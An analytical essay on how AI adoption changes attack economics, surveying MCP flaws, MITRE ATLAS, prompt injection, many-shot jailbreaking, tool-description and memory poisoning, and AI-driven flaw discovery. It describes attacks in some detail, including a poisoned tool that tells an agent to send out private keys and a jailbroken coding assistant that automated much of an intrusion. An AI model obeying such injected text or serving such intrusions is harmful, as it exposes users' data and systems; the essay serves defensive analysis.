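Securelist points out that Macs had many exploitable flaws long before criminals used them, as the public Month of Apple Bugs project had shown in 2007. This fits the argument that wider adoption attracts attackers. Neglect also played a part, because the Flashback malware used a Java flaw that Apple had left unpatched for 48 days after Oracle, which maintains Java, released a fix.

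O'Donnell acknowledged that his model leaves out the cost of switching from Windows to Macs. A security specialist quoted in Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack* thought this cost kept attacks on Macs rare, since criminals could buy Windows malware ready-made but had to build their own tools for Macs. If N is the number of computers, v the value of each and c the cost of new tools and skills, the market-share threshold becomes (1 − p + c/Nv)/(2 − p). With p = 0.8 and c equal to a tenth of Nv, it rises from 17% to 25%. As N grows, c/Nv shrinks towards zero, so the number of computers matters as well as market share. A kit such as Weyland-Yutani BOT also lowers the threshold, by reducing c.

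The model also covers a single attacker choosing between two platforms. When thousands of criminals compete for the same Windows victims, a newcomer may earn more from Macs well before the threshold, which would explain why a few attackers moved early and most stayed with Windows. Mac malware has since become common enough for researchers to assemble a large-scale dataset of it, *MALET & Katalina* (2026).

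For AI products, the most useful part of the model may be p, the share of attacks that the leading product stops. If the leading assistant improves from stopping 80% of attacks to stopping 95%, the market share at which an unprotected rival becomes worth attacking falls from 17% to 4.8%. The rival's users can then become a worthwhile target even if the rival changed nothing and gained no customers.

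### Five ways in which adoption raises the danger

In O'Donnell's model, wider adoption matters only because it raises the payoff. But it also lowers attackers' costs, because a large pool of victims creates a market for tools. In the insurer's case, suppose somebody else spends the £20,000 and sells the finished software for £500. The buyer breaks even at 1,250 customers instead of 50,000, so the insurer with 30,000 customers is now worth attacking, at least for the first few buyers. Weyland-Yutani BOT had this effect for Macs. Engadget reports that it let people without technical skills build web pages that stole passwords.

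AI is also reducing attackers' costs, regardless of how many people use the system under attack. According to Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments*, a group linked to China reportedly automated 80% to 90% of an attack by jailbreaking a coding assistant. Cheaper attempts could undo the protection that Florêncio and Herley describe, which depends on how much it costs to attack each victim. If the thief's cost per attempt falls from 60p to 40p, an attack that lost money at any scale becomes profitable above 200,000 customers.

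The second mechanism is an increase in untrusted input, which can happen even if no one becomes more interested in attacking. Suppose the insurer's assistant barely meets the requirement that at most one hostile email in 1,000 may alter a summary. If 20 hostile emails arrive each month, one should succeed about every four years. If 5,000 arrive, about five should succeed every month. The assistant meets its requirement in both cases, but the insurer probably chose one in 1,000 expecting the smaller number of emails.

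Organisations themselves decide to widen an assistant's permissions. People who find an assistant useful want to connect it to more things, and Help Net Security describes firms whose assistants can query internal databases, propose changes to source code and book services. Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting language models to tools and data. One attacker hid instructions in an issue, a kind of public bug report, on the code-hosting site GitHub. An agent read the issue through GitHub's MCP server, a program that offers GitHub's tools to a model, and leaked data from private repositories. Being able to read public issues would have been fairly harmless if the agent could not also read private code. An organisation can add users without adding permissions, so it has more control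 over this mechanism than over the other four.

Shared models and components let one flaw affect many organisations at once. Suppose 100 firms each have a 1% chance of a breach in a year. The expected number of breaches is one, and if they are independent, the chance of ten or more in the same year is less than one in a million. If all 100 firms use one component with a 1% chance of a serious flaw that attackers exploit everywhere, the expected number is still one, but there is a 1% chance that every firm suffers a breach. Shared components can also make small firms worth attacking. An insurer with 30,000 customers is too small to justify the original £20,000 attack. But if its supplier sells the same assistant to four more insurers of that size, the thief can reach 150,000 accounts and make £40,000, so each insurer's risk depends on what the other four buy.

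The fifth mechanism is that more people look for flaws. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (2010), Clark, Frei and colleagues found that a program's first flaw tended to take longer to discover than the next, even though the easiest flaws should still be there at the start. They called this quiet initial period a honeymoon and attributed it to the time attackers need to become familiar with new software. They also found that reused old code contributed heavily to the flaws discovered, which suggests that new software has a shorter honeymoon if attackers already know its parts.

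The honeymoon lasts only until attackers become familiar with the software, and automated search, like popularity, can speed that up. *VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that traces how input flows through an MCP server's code, then uses a language model to write and refine prompts until an agent triggers the suspected flaw. The researchers ran it on 39,884 public repositories, including many that no human attacker would have found worth reading. Their aim was to report the flaws, but the threat model in *MCP-in-SoS* (Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an attacker could also use analysis tools to find them. Obscurity protects a project less when inspecting one more project takes almost no extra effort.

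### Evidence from MCP, OpenClaw and an expert panel

MCP is a natural test case because it has spread quickly. Kumar and colleagues cite industry reports of well over 10,000 deployments little more than a year after its introduction. The repositories that Sun and colleagues scanned suggest a similar scale, though a public repository may have no users. For agents in general, Help Net Security summarises a 2026 Cisco report in which most organisations planned to use agents in business functions and 29% felt prepared to secure them. That gap is large, though some organisations may not carry out their plans, and Cisco has a commercial interest in the finding because it sells security products.

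*Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (He, Patel and Wang, 2026) collects the flaws publicly reported in MCP software through February 2026. A search of CVE, the main public register of software flaws, returned 119 records, but 72 used the letters MCP for something else, and others were duplicates, invalid, incomplete or mentioned the protocol only in passing. Of the 24 that remained, 14 were critical and seven high in severity. Two-thirds of the 24 were of three familiar kinds. In command injection, a program passes an attacker's input to the operating system as a command. In path traversal, the input leads the program to files outside the folder it should stay in. In remote code execution, the attacker gets the program to run code of the attacker's choosing.

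Anthropic's own MCP server for Git, a tool that programmers use to track changes to code, had a flaw of the first kind. The server passed the arguments of some requests straight to Git without checking them. Anyone who could influence those arguments, for instance by prompt injection, could run commands with the server's privileges, which typically give access to a developer's files and passwords. He and colleagues suggest that such privileged access may explain why so many of the flaws were severe. None of the six cases they studied closely needed a new attack technique.

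Flaws in shared components spread furthest. A TypeScript software kit for building MCP programs originally left a protection against DNS rebinding switched off. In that attack, a malicious website changes the address behind its own name so that a visitor's browser connects to a program on the visitor's own machine. Developers who used the kit inherited the flaw even if their own code was sound, and they got the fix when they updated.

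The dataset is weaker evidence about timing than it appears. He and colleagues cautiously infer from a burst of seven disclosures in January 2026 that discovery is at an early and rapidly changing stage. But 20 of the 24 records give only a year, and the researchers dated those to 1 January. Fourteen records fall in January 2025, so at least six of the seven in January 2026 must also have been dated this way. Counting by year gives 17 records for 2025 and seven for the first two months of 2026, which suggests a faster pace, but with so few records, one team's search could account for the whole difference. The dataset also records flaws, while the adoption argument is about attacks.

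The number of flaws found also depends on what researchers search for. Kumar and colleagues ran code analysers on 222 MCP servers written in Python and found at least one known type of weakness in 191 of them, or 86%. Sun and colleagues found 106 previously unknown flaws in their 39,884 repositories, about one for every 376. The rates differ so much because an analyser flags code that looks dangerous, whereas Sun and colleagues counted only flaws of three types for which they had produced a working attack. The 86% is a better guide to how carelessly people write these servers, and the smaller figure to how many an attacker with known methods could break into through an agent.

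MITRE, the organisation behind the ATLAS catalogue, investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can make decisions and complete tasks without continuous human oversight. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) reports that such systems introduce "new exploit execution paths". This is compatible with the finding that MCP's flaws are of old types, because an agent can give an attacker a new way to reach an old flaw. MITRE also identified chokepoint techniques, which many of the attacks rely on, so blocking one disrupts every attack that needs it. These incidents are good evidence that wide permissions are dangerous, but incidents on one platform can't show how the number of attacks varies with the number of users.

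Expert opinion gives the adoption argument some support. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The survey's 24 risks included the security of AI systems, in which 103 participants claimed expertise. The panel placed cyberattacks that use AI among the five most severe risks, but not the security of AI systems. It rated finance and insurance as highly vulnerable to security flaws in AI systems.

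One expert surveyed by Saeri and colleagues expects the attack surface to grow faster than defenders can harden it if organisations carry on as they are. With practical safeguards, this expert expects the worst outcomes to become less likely but substantial incidents to stay common, because adoption keeps growing. Another participant, who tests AI projects by attacking them, reported that criminals now sell AI tools as services that automate finding flaws and writing personalised attacks. The researchers chose such comments partly because they reflected views that several experts shared. The comments are still opinions, and the researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues.

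### Defenders, detection and missing data

Adoption brings defenders and money as well as attackers. A supplier with a million customers can spread the cost of a security team over all of them, just as a criminal toolmaker can spread the cost of a kit over its buyers. Popularity can also pressure a slow supplier. After the Flashback malware spread, Apple released a fix for Java and, within a week, two more updates that removed the malware and disabled Java. Windows had many more users than the Mac throughout this period, and Engadget judged Windows 7 to be Microsoft's most secure version so far. Attackers adapted to the better defences by relying less on flaws in Windows and more on tricking people into installing malware.

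This objection weakens the claim that a popular system must be more dangerous, but the case for revising requirements still holds, because a supplier has to notice new attackers before it can spend money on defending against them. Whether users end up safer depends on whether suppliers or attackers respond faster, which can vary by product. A fix to a shared MCP kit protects everyone who installs the fix, while a small firm that wrote its own server has to find and repair the flaw alone.

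A second objection is that reports rise when people look harder, even if attacks don't. By the time Sun and colleagues published, their MCP findings had received 67 CVE identifiers, nearly three times the 24 flaws that He and colleagues had confirmed from all sources. A chart of CVE records would show a sharp rise, but most of those flaws were probably there before Sun and colleagues scanned for them. The same bias affects the history of the Mac. The magazine ;login: describes a large set of security data in which Mac malware was scarce, but so were Macs with the software that would have detected it. Early reports of Mac malware may have been rare partly because few Macs could detect it.

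Companies that sell protection also have a reason to report rising danger, as Engadget points out. Kaspersky, which sells antivirus software, counted about 250 instances of Apple malware by April 2012, up from almost none in 2003. Its count may well be right, but it would be more informative alongside the number of Macs in use and the effort Kaspersky put into looking.

To separate these effects, researchers would need three measurements over several years. The first is the number of attacks on decoys, which are fake systems built only to record attacks. A researcher could put the same weakness into two sets of decoys, one imitating a popular agent platform and the other an obscure one, and leave both unchanged as adoption grows. The second is the number of reported breaches per deployment, which requires a count of deployments. The third is what the same scanner, with the same settings,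 finds in a new random sample of projects each year. The table shows what each explanation predicts as adoption grows, if no other explanation applies.

| Explanation | Attempts per decoy | Reported breaches per deployment | Flaws per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers follow the payoff | Rise on the popular platform | Rise | No change |
| The same risk applies to more systems | No change | No change | No change |
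| People look harder | No change | Rise | No change |
| Defenders improve faster than attackers | No change or a rise | Fall | Fall |

The third measurement is the easiest to start because Sun and colleagues have released their scanner. The second is harder because nobody has to register an MCP server and firms often keep breaches private. An organisation can still keep its own version by recording each month how many people use its AI system, how many untrusted documents the system reads, how many attempted attacks the monitors catch and how sensitive those monitors are. If detected attempts grow faster than the number of documents while the monitors' sensitivity stays the same, attackers are probably taking more interest in the system.

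## New attack classes and the pace at which they are found

An organisation's monitors mostly count known kinds of attack. To plan next year's requirements, the insurer also needs a rough estimate of how often new kinds appear, which could be every week or every few years depending on what counts as new. MITRE's ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI reportedly gained 18 techniques within weeks in late 2025, and CVE, the public register of software flaws, took in more than twice as many records in 2026 as in 2025. But researchers have described only a handful of fundamentally different ways to attack a machine-learning system since 2013.

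### A test for a new class

An attack belongs to a new class if existing controls, even when correctly applied, do not cover it because it exploits a weakness they do not target. An attack that succeeds only because a firm never installed a control, or installed it badly, is not a new class. If a correctly installed control fails against the weakness it targets, the attack is only a new technique, and the control was narrower than its buyers believed. For example, a reworded prompt that gets past a filter is a new technique.

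Prompt injection passes the test, because parameterised queries, the cure for SQL injection, do nothing to stop it.

Indirect prompt injection, in which the system fetches a document or web page containing the attacker's text, is harder to classify. It resembles a problem that Norm Hardy described in 1988 in *The Confused Deputy*. The problem involved a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run. The compiler had permission to write to a directory that held both its usage statistics and the billing records. Users could choose a file for its debugging output. When one user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the bills. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to separate the permissions it used for its own records from those it used on the user's behalf.

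Hardy's remedy was to attach the permission to the request, so that the compiler writes a user's output with only that user's rights. The insurer's stage B rule is a version of this, since it limits each request to the record of the customer whose file is open. The rule stops a hostile email from fetching another customer's data, but the email can still get the assistant to describe a suspicious claim as routine, because the assistant already has permission to summarise that claim. Hardy's compiler misused its authority, but it never mistook the contents of a file for a command. Indirect injection therefore exploits a weakness that the confused deputy did not have, although Hardy's remedy limits the damage. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre calls the language model an inherently confusable deputy, which seems about right.

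In *SoK*, a survey of prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) reach a compatible conclusion about newer designs that restrict what an agent may do with each piece of data: even the strongest guarantees these designs offer cover only the flow of control and data, and do not stop the model from confusing instructions with data.

Many-shot jailbreaking meets one condition of the test, because safety training did not stop it, but fails the other, because the weakness it exploits was already known. Anil, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic described the attack in 2024. They filled a prompt with up to 256 invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions, then asked a harmful question of their own. Models trained to refuse such questions answered them, and more training of the same kind only raised the number of dialogues an attacker needed. Researchers already knew that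 models imitate patterns in their prompt, and some had jailbroken models with a few such examples in 2023. Long prompts made this weak technique strong, so the controls still had to change. In one of Anthropic's tests, screening and altering the prompt before it reached the model cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

An attacker can poison a tool's description, the text that explains to a model what the tool does, by hiding instructions in it. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025 with a tool that added two numbers. The tool's description included hidden instructions to read the user's private keys and pass them as an extra argument. Damianakis and Psounis regard such attacks, and the poisoning of an agent's memory, as new channels for familiar attack constructions.

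Their taxonomy partly guarantees that answer. Its six classes depend on whether the attacker manipulates the instruction itself, its apparent source, how easily a filter can read it, the reason for complying, the situation the model thinks it is in, or the form of the response. The taxonomy ignores how the text reaches the model, so a new channel can never be a new class. But the test above gives the same result, because a rule against obeying outsiders' text also covers tool descriptions, provided the team applies it to them. Teams could easily miss this because descriptions written by their own developers carry almost as much authority as the system's main instructions. The threat model therefore needs an entry for tool descriptions, even though the attack class is old.

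### Attacks on machine learning since 2013

New classes have tended to follow new capabilities or new ways of deploying models. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could change an image so slightly that a person saw no difference, and a network would misclassify it. They found the change by optimisation, using the network's own gradients, which show how its output responds to each pixel. Deep networks had just become good enough at recognising images for people to rely on them. Ordinary input checks were no help, since the altered image was a perfectly valid image. (The date is a little arbitrary. Spammers had been rewording messages to get past statistical filters for about a decade.)

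Model extraction became practical when cloud companies began to sell predictions by the query. Keeping a file on a private server is normally enough to protect it, but *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr et al., 2016) showed that customers could reconstruct a model from its predictions. If the service uses logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum of inputs x into a probability p, then ln(p/(1 − p)) = w·x + b, where w holds the secret weights and b is a constant. Each query gives one linear equation, so a customer can recover a model with 30 inputs from 31 well-chosen queries. The attack needs so few queries because the service returns an exact probability instead of just a yes or no.

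The same services made membership inference possible. Shokri and colleagues showed in 2017 that an attacker could often tell from a model's outputs whether a particular person's record was in its training data, because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they trained on. If the training data came from one clinic's patients, finding a person's record in it reveals that they were a patient there, even if the clinic kept every record secret.

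Prompt injection requires a general model that follows instructions in ordinary language and an application that inserts strangers' text after its own instructions. GPT-3 and the products built on it met both conditions by 2022, the year Simon Willison named the attack. Indirect injection followed once assistants could fetch text that no user had typed. In February 2023, the month Microsoft launched a chat assistant in its Bing search engine, Greshake and colleagues showed that hidden text on a web page could take over the assistant.

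Attacks on tools and memory arrived with agents. Invariant Labs published its poisoned calculator five months after Anthropic introduced MCP. Damianakis and Psounis list several working attacks from 2025 on commercial products. One of them, EchoLeak, took data out of Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking on anything, and another took over an account through a browser that an agent operates. In February 2026, researchers at the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to plant instructions in the future prompts of OpenClaw, the open-source agent. MITRE (2026) reports that the attacker could then send it new commands from a remote server. OpenClaw's memory made this easier because it stored scraped web text, the user's commands and the output of third-party add-ons in the same way, with no expiry date and no record of how much to trust each one.

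Of these attacks, those from 2013, 2016, 2017 and 2022 pass the test for a new class. The later ones are serious, but they exploit the same weakness as prompt injection to reach more valuable targets by more routes. Four classes in a decade are too few to show whether the pace is rising, and people may recognise a class only years after its first example.

The first published attack on Bing's assistant came less than a month after its release, and the first on MCP came five months after its release. An insurer about to give its assistant a memory can therefore learn more by asking what text could end up in that memory than by waiting for a catalogue to list the attack.

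### Why catalogues grow faster than knowledge

ATLAS seems suited to measuring the pace of discovery because it is public and MITRE dates each version. MITRE (2021) counted 30 techniques in October 2021. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives 66 for version 5.0.0, released in September 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide from a security company, cites MITRE's changelog for a total of 84 in version 5.1.0 that November, a rise of 27%. The reference page *MITRE ATLAS* gives the same total for version 5.4.0, released in February 2026, even though Vectra AI describes additions in that release, so one figure may be copied from the other. The total of 84 still needs to be checked against MITRE's own files.

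Even if the count is exact, researchers very probably did not discover 18 ways of attacking AI in those weeks. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) offer a more ordinary explanation in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense ran a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and several banks, which helped to add or develop more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. The project also made it easier to submit entries and moved ATLAS to monthly releases. When more people write entries and MITRE publishes them more often, the total rises even if attackers find no new methods.

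Many of the entries describe old attacks in a new setting. Version 5.0.0 added 15 entries, including eight sub-techniques. One of the additions, taking credentials from an agent's configuration, is the theft of passwords from a settings file. MITRE also renamed an existing entry from "LLM Plugin Compromise" to "AI Agent Tool Invocation". In its OpenClaw investigation, MITRE reports seven new techniques unique to that agent, but also that attackers or testers had already used all of the techniques elsewhere, so none of the seven would meet the test for a new class.

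Zenity, a company that sells security for agents and contributed to the first ATLAS update of 2026, describes the ATLAS entry AI Agent Clickbait as a new class of attack that traditional security models don't contain. An attacker designs a web page so that an agent browsing on someone's behalf clicks, copies or downloads the wrong thing. Zenity's examples include instructions hidden in a page's HTML, which are indirect prompt injection. A misleading button that contains no instruction is a better candidate for a new class, though such buttons have long fooled people too. The entry is useful in a checklist for a firm that deploys browsing agents, but it is weak evidence that a new class of attack has been discovered.

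A mature list of attack techniques can grow slowly, as MITRE's older ATT&CK catalogue shows. Its section on company networks had 697 active techniques and sub-techniques in version 19.1, according to *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026), and 706 in version 20, according to MITRE's *Updates* (October 2026). That is a net gain of about 1% during a year in which the number of disclosed software flaws more than doubled. Reorganisation also changes the totals. In April, MITRE split one tactic, Defense Evasion, into two (*Updates*, April 2026), and in October it revived a mobile technique that had last appeared in version 11.

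The grades of evidence in ATLAS are a better measure of pace than the totals. Since version 5.0.0, MITRE has marked each technique as "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in a red-team exercise or on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Tracking when each technique moves up a grade could show how long defenders have between the research and the first real attack. But a single incident is enough for "realized", so the grade doesn't measure how often attackers use a technique, and its date depends on when a victim reports the incident.

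Attacks can become more frequent without any new technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 prompt injections, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite a Google measurement in which malicious prompt injections increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

A catalogue can also miss a real change. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for using its Claude models in cyberattacks. They chose accounts with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK, which makes it less surprising that all 13,873 actions they recorded fitted its existing categories. One case was a 2025 spying campaign whose operators let an AI agent carry out most of the steps without human direction. It got the highest possible risk score, although it used 30 techniques, fewer than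 some low-risk accounts. It was dangerous because the agent chained the steps together and decided what to try next, and ATT&CK has no entry for that.

NIST's taxonomy errs in the other direction. Its first draft, in 2019, covered poisoning, evasion, and query-based attacks such as extraction and membership inference. The next edition, in January 2024, added attacks on generative AI, including prompt injection. The March 2025 edition, by Vassilev and colleagues, reorganised the generative AI section and gave more space to agents. One major new family of attacks in five years is close to the pace of the history above. But a standards body publishes late by design, and NIST's taxonomy did not include prompt injection until about 16 months after Willison named it.

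### Estimating the chance that the next finding is new

Totals can't show how much remains to be found. Marcel Böhme, who studies automated software testing, borrowed a method for estimating this from ecology in *STADS: Software Testing as Species Discovery* (2018). An ecologist who has trapped insects for a month wants to know how likely the next one is to belong to a species not yet caught. Böhme treats each test input as a trapped insect and each distinct program behaviour, such as a particular crash, as a species.

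The basic estimate comes from Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good. If n findings include f₁ species that have turned up exactly once, the chance that the next finding is a new species is about f₁/n. This is because a finding picked at random from the n would be new to someone who had seen only the others exactly when its species occurs once, and the chance of picking such a finding is f₁/n. If species i has probability pᵢ, both the expected value of f₁/n and the chance that finding number n is new equal the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹ over all species.

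Suppose the insurer pays testers to attack its assistant and sorts 100 successful attacks by technique. Six techniques appear 41, 27, 15, 8, 3 and 2 times, and four others appear once each. Then f₁ is 4, and the chance that the next success uses an unseen technique is about 4%. The insurer can expect roughly one new technique in the next 25 successes. With only 100 successes the estimate is imprecise, and a standard approximation gives a 95% range of zero to about 9%. If the testers return a year later and 15 of their 100 successes use techniques that appear only once, the insurer has some reason to think its list is less complete than it had hoped.

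The calculation assumes that each finding is a random draw from a fixed population, but security findings violate that assumption in several ways. A published catalogue lists every technique once, so f₁/n would always be 1. A bounty programme that pays only the first person to report a flaw has a milder form of the same problem, because people have no incentive to submit duplicates. Testers who copy a recently popular attack push the estimate down. If the insurer blocks the most common technique, attackers move to others, and the old counts no longer describe the attacks in use. Böhme and colleagues found a related bias in automated testing in 2021, where the best tools reuse inputs that produced new behaviour and therefore never sample at random.

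The estimate also depends on how a team sorts its findings. If the insurer sorted its ten techniques into two classes, with dozens of successes in each, f₁ would be zero and so would the estimated chance of a new class. That estimate would be worthless as a forecast, because new classes have usually come with new features, and a sample of attacks on the old assistant can't include attacks on a memory it didn't yet have. The estimate also weights techniques by how often testers find them, but a technique that makes up 1% of findings could account for most of the possible loss.

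The best public data for this kind of estimate probably come from competitions, where organisers keep the failures and near-repeats. Damianakis and Psounis merged 20 public datasets into 444,498 distinct attack instructions, including every distinct entry to two contests in which only about 2% of entries succeeded. In the several thousand records they labelled, most attacks combined several techniques but drew on only a few of the six mechanisms. This supports the view that instances are practically unlimited but classes are few. However, the six mechanisms were derived by reasoning about how models work before the data were labelled, and labellers tend to use whatever categories they are given. Damianakis and Psounis present the set's coverage as a hypothesis that a new attack could refute.

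### The flood of ordinary software flaws

AI systems also run on ordinary software, and a flaw in that software can expose them without any new class of attack. Two of the four OpenClaw incidents that MITRE investigated began this way. In one, a researcher found hundreds of the agent's control panels open to the internet. In the other, a malicious web page made the victim's browser send OpenClaw a request the victim never intended. The request changed the agent's settings and let a researcher run code on the machine. Web developers have known about this second flaw, cross-site request forgery, for more than 20 years.

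The pace did change for flaws of this sort in 2026. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a November preprint that shares only its short title with the survey of prompt injection, compared claims about AI's ability to find flaws with a decade of public records. Three of its six authors work at NIST. It has not yet been peer reviewed, and the team used AI agents heavily to collect and grade the evidence on capability, though two of the authors checked every graded step. The disclosure figures come more directly from public databases.

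CVE received 39,638 records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026. The monthly figure rose from 4,302 in January 2026 to 16,949 in October. Records increased for every type of flaw and at about two-thirds of the largest issuers, though changes in how organisations report could explain part of the rise. Six issuers, including GitHub, Microsoft and the Linux kernel project, account for two-thirds of the rise. The share of records rated critical or high also grew, from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. It still grew when Lbath and colleagues compared only the same issuers and the same types of flaw. Where they could date the code, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent as in 2025.

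Lbath and colleagues counted 268 records from 2025 that credit an AI system with the discovery, and 2,290 from January to October 2026, which is still under 3% of that period's records. Most records name no tool, so the true share must be higher, but nobody knows by how much. Companies and projects published 2.8 times as many flaws in their own software as a year earlier, while outside researchers and bounty programmes published 1.6 times as many. That would make sense if AI tools help most when the searcher has the source code and can fix the flaws.

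The old flaws illustrate that the species estimate applies only to the search method that produced the data. Automated testers had run on some of this code for years and had nearly stopped finding anything, which would have put f₁/n close to zero. Language models search by reading code and reasoning about it, so they draw from a different population of flaws.

Two other measurements barely changed. Lbath and colleagues measured the time from report to fix in a sample of 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and gives the software's maker 120 days to fix them. The median for fixed flaws stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter was worse, at 148 days, but that figure is based on 28 cases. They measured the time from disclosure to attack using the list of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity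 agency. Among flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was two to five days in every year from 2022 to 2026, and between 24% and 30% were on the list by the day the record appeared.

Figures from the security company Mandiant seem to contradict this. The average time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to an estimated minus seven days in 2025, which means that attacks began, on average, a week before the patch was released. But most of that fall had happened by 2023, when AI systems were not yet finding flaws in real software. Mandiant also counts from the patch and uses a mean, which a few very early attacks can pull down.

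In April 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe flaws, almost always without human help. It gave access only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. Lbath and colleagues report that independent firms assessed 1,752 of the findings and confirmed 90.6% of them. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has used suites of test tasks to track the same rise in ability. In December 2025, before the restricted models appeared, it estimated that the length of cyber task a model could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months. Research by the institute and the research group Epoch AI also suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models by only four to seven months.

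The unchanged pace of fixes and attacks is compatible with AI finding flaws this well, and with attackers soon being able to download something similar, because the figures cover different stages and leave out different cases. The institute's tasks measure what a model can do on a prepared target. Glasswing's figures count flaws found, most of which have not yet been fixed. By early November Anthropic had sent outside maintainers 5,087 reports, and they had fixed 629, or about 12%. The other 4,458 cannot affect the median repair time, which covers only fixed flaws. For example, if a maintainer used to receive ten reports a month and fix each in 100 days, and now receives 50 and fixes ten in 100 days, the median is still 100 days, but the backlog grows by 40 reports a month.

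The Zero Day Initiative is also an unusually orderly way to report vulnerabilities. Its 120-day deadline pulls the median towards 120 days, and none of the sampled advisories credits an AI system. Chrome, which fixes its own code, handled outsiders' reports in a median of 36 to 45 days in 2026, and reports that named an AI finder in 16 to 26 days. By contrast, most large programmes that sent maintainers reports in bulk had between 5% and 26% of them fixed. Fix rates were also low before AI systems began reporting bugs. Between 2019 and 2023, 26% of the reports from an automated tester for the Linux kernel were fixed within 90 days.

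The attack figures have a similar gap, since CISA's list covers only attacks that were noticed and confirmed. A median delay also does not measure how many flaws attackers used. Attackers may not need new flaws yet. Verizon reports that in 2025 organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws that attackers were already known to be using, so attackers could still exploit the rest. Lbath and colleagues leave two explanations open. Defenders may have handled more findings without slowing down, or attackers may not yet use these systems at scale or in ways that the lists record.

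One early sign of strain is that people are finding the same flaw independently. Finders usually give a maintainer about 90 days before they publish, on the assumption that nobody else will find the flaw in the meantime. An older estimate that only 5.7% of privately held flaws were rediscovered each year supported that assumption. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, within six weeks, and attackers were trying to exploit it before the agreed publication date. The Linux kernel's maintainers now ask finders to treat any flaw they find with a language model as already public.

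## How long a defence lasts

A fix for an ordinary software flaw normally removes the flaw permanently from every copy that installs it. Fixes to systems built on language models vary more in how long they last. Some block only one wording of an attack and work until someone rephrases it. Others remove something that every version of the attack needs, and may work for years.

### Three kinds of repair

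Suppose the insurer has not yet limited the stage B assistant to the file that the employee has open. A stranger hides an instruction in an email to the insurer, which causes the assistant to copy details from another customer's file into a summary. The insurer could respond in three ways.

A defender could add the sentence used in an attack to a list of blocked text. This takes minutes and stops that one attack, but a paraphrase gets through.

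A defence could strip from every email any text that a human reader would not see. This would stop attacks that rely on hidden text, whatever that text says, but instructions in visible text would still reach the model.

Another option is to make the database return only the record of the customer whose file is open. The model remains as easy to mislead as before, but the attack no longer works because the assistant has no other customer's details to copy. This restriction also means employees can no longer ask the assistant to compare two customers' claims. It doesn't prevent harms that don't require other customers' records, such as a misleading summary of the customer's own claim.

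### How far repeated testing can get

Most security teams work by finding attacks and repairing them, round after round. Majumdar and Chavan prove what this process can achieve when the set of possible attacks is fixed and finite. They assume that every attack that still works has at least some fixed, positive probability of being found in the next round of testing, that every attack found gets a repair that works, and that later updates never undo a repair.

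Let T be the number of rounds it takes until no attack in X works any more. Then

P(T > t) ≤ N(1 − ε)ᵗ

The left side is the probability that at least one attack still works after t rounds. A given attack survives one round with probability at most 1 − ε, so it survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵗ. The chance that any of the N attacks survives is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, which gives the factor N. Since (1 − ε)ᵗ shrinks towards zero as testing continues, so does the probability that any attack still works.

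With 100 attacks and ε = 1%, the formula gives a bound of 37 after 100 rounds, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound falls to 66% after 500 rounds and below 5% after 757. Doubling the number of attacks, N, adds only about 69 rounds, whereas halving ε doubles the number of rounds needed. But N also limits ε when each round tries only one attack. The chances of finding each attack can't add up to more than 1, so ε can be at most 1/N at the start. With a million attacks and ε at that maximum, the bound takes about 17 million rounds to reach 5%.

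A message of 20 words drawn from a vocabulary of 1,000 can take 10⁶⁰ forms, so even a million messages are a very small share of the possibilities. Even if only a tiny fraction of the possible messages are attacks, there are too many to fix one at a time, so a repair has to cover more than the attack that prompted it.

Majumdar and Chavan give formulas for how much difference it makes whether a repair covers one attack or a whole family. Suppose there are 100 working attacks in 10 families of 10, and one of the 100 is tried at random each round. If every repair covers a single attack and k attacks remain, the chance of hitting one of them in a given round is k/100, so the expected wait for the next repair is 100/k rounds. Adding these waits from k = 100 down to k = 1 gives 100 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100), or about 519 rounds to repair all the attacks. If every repair covers a whole family, the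 same calculation for 10 families gives 10 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10), or about 29 rounds.

Finding the last ten attacks takes about 293 of the 519 rounds, more than half. When only one attack is left, 99 tests in 100 find nothing. After a long run of clean results, a manager might well cut the testing budget before the last attack is found.

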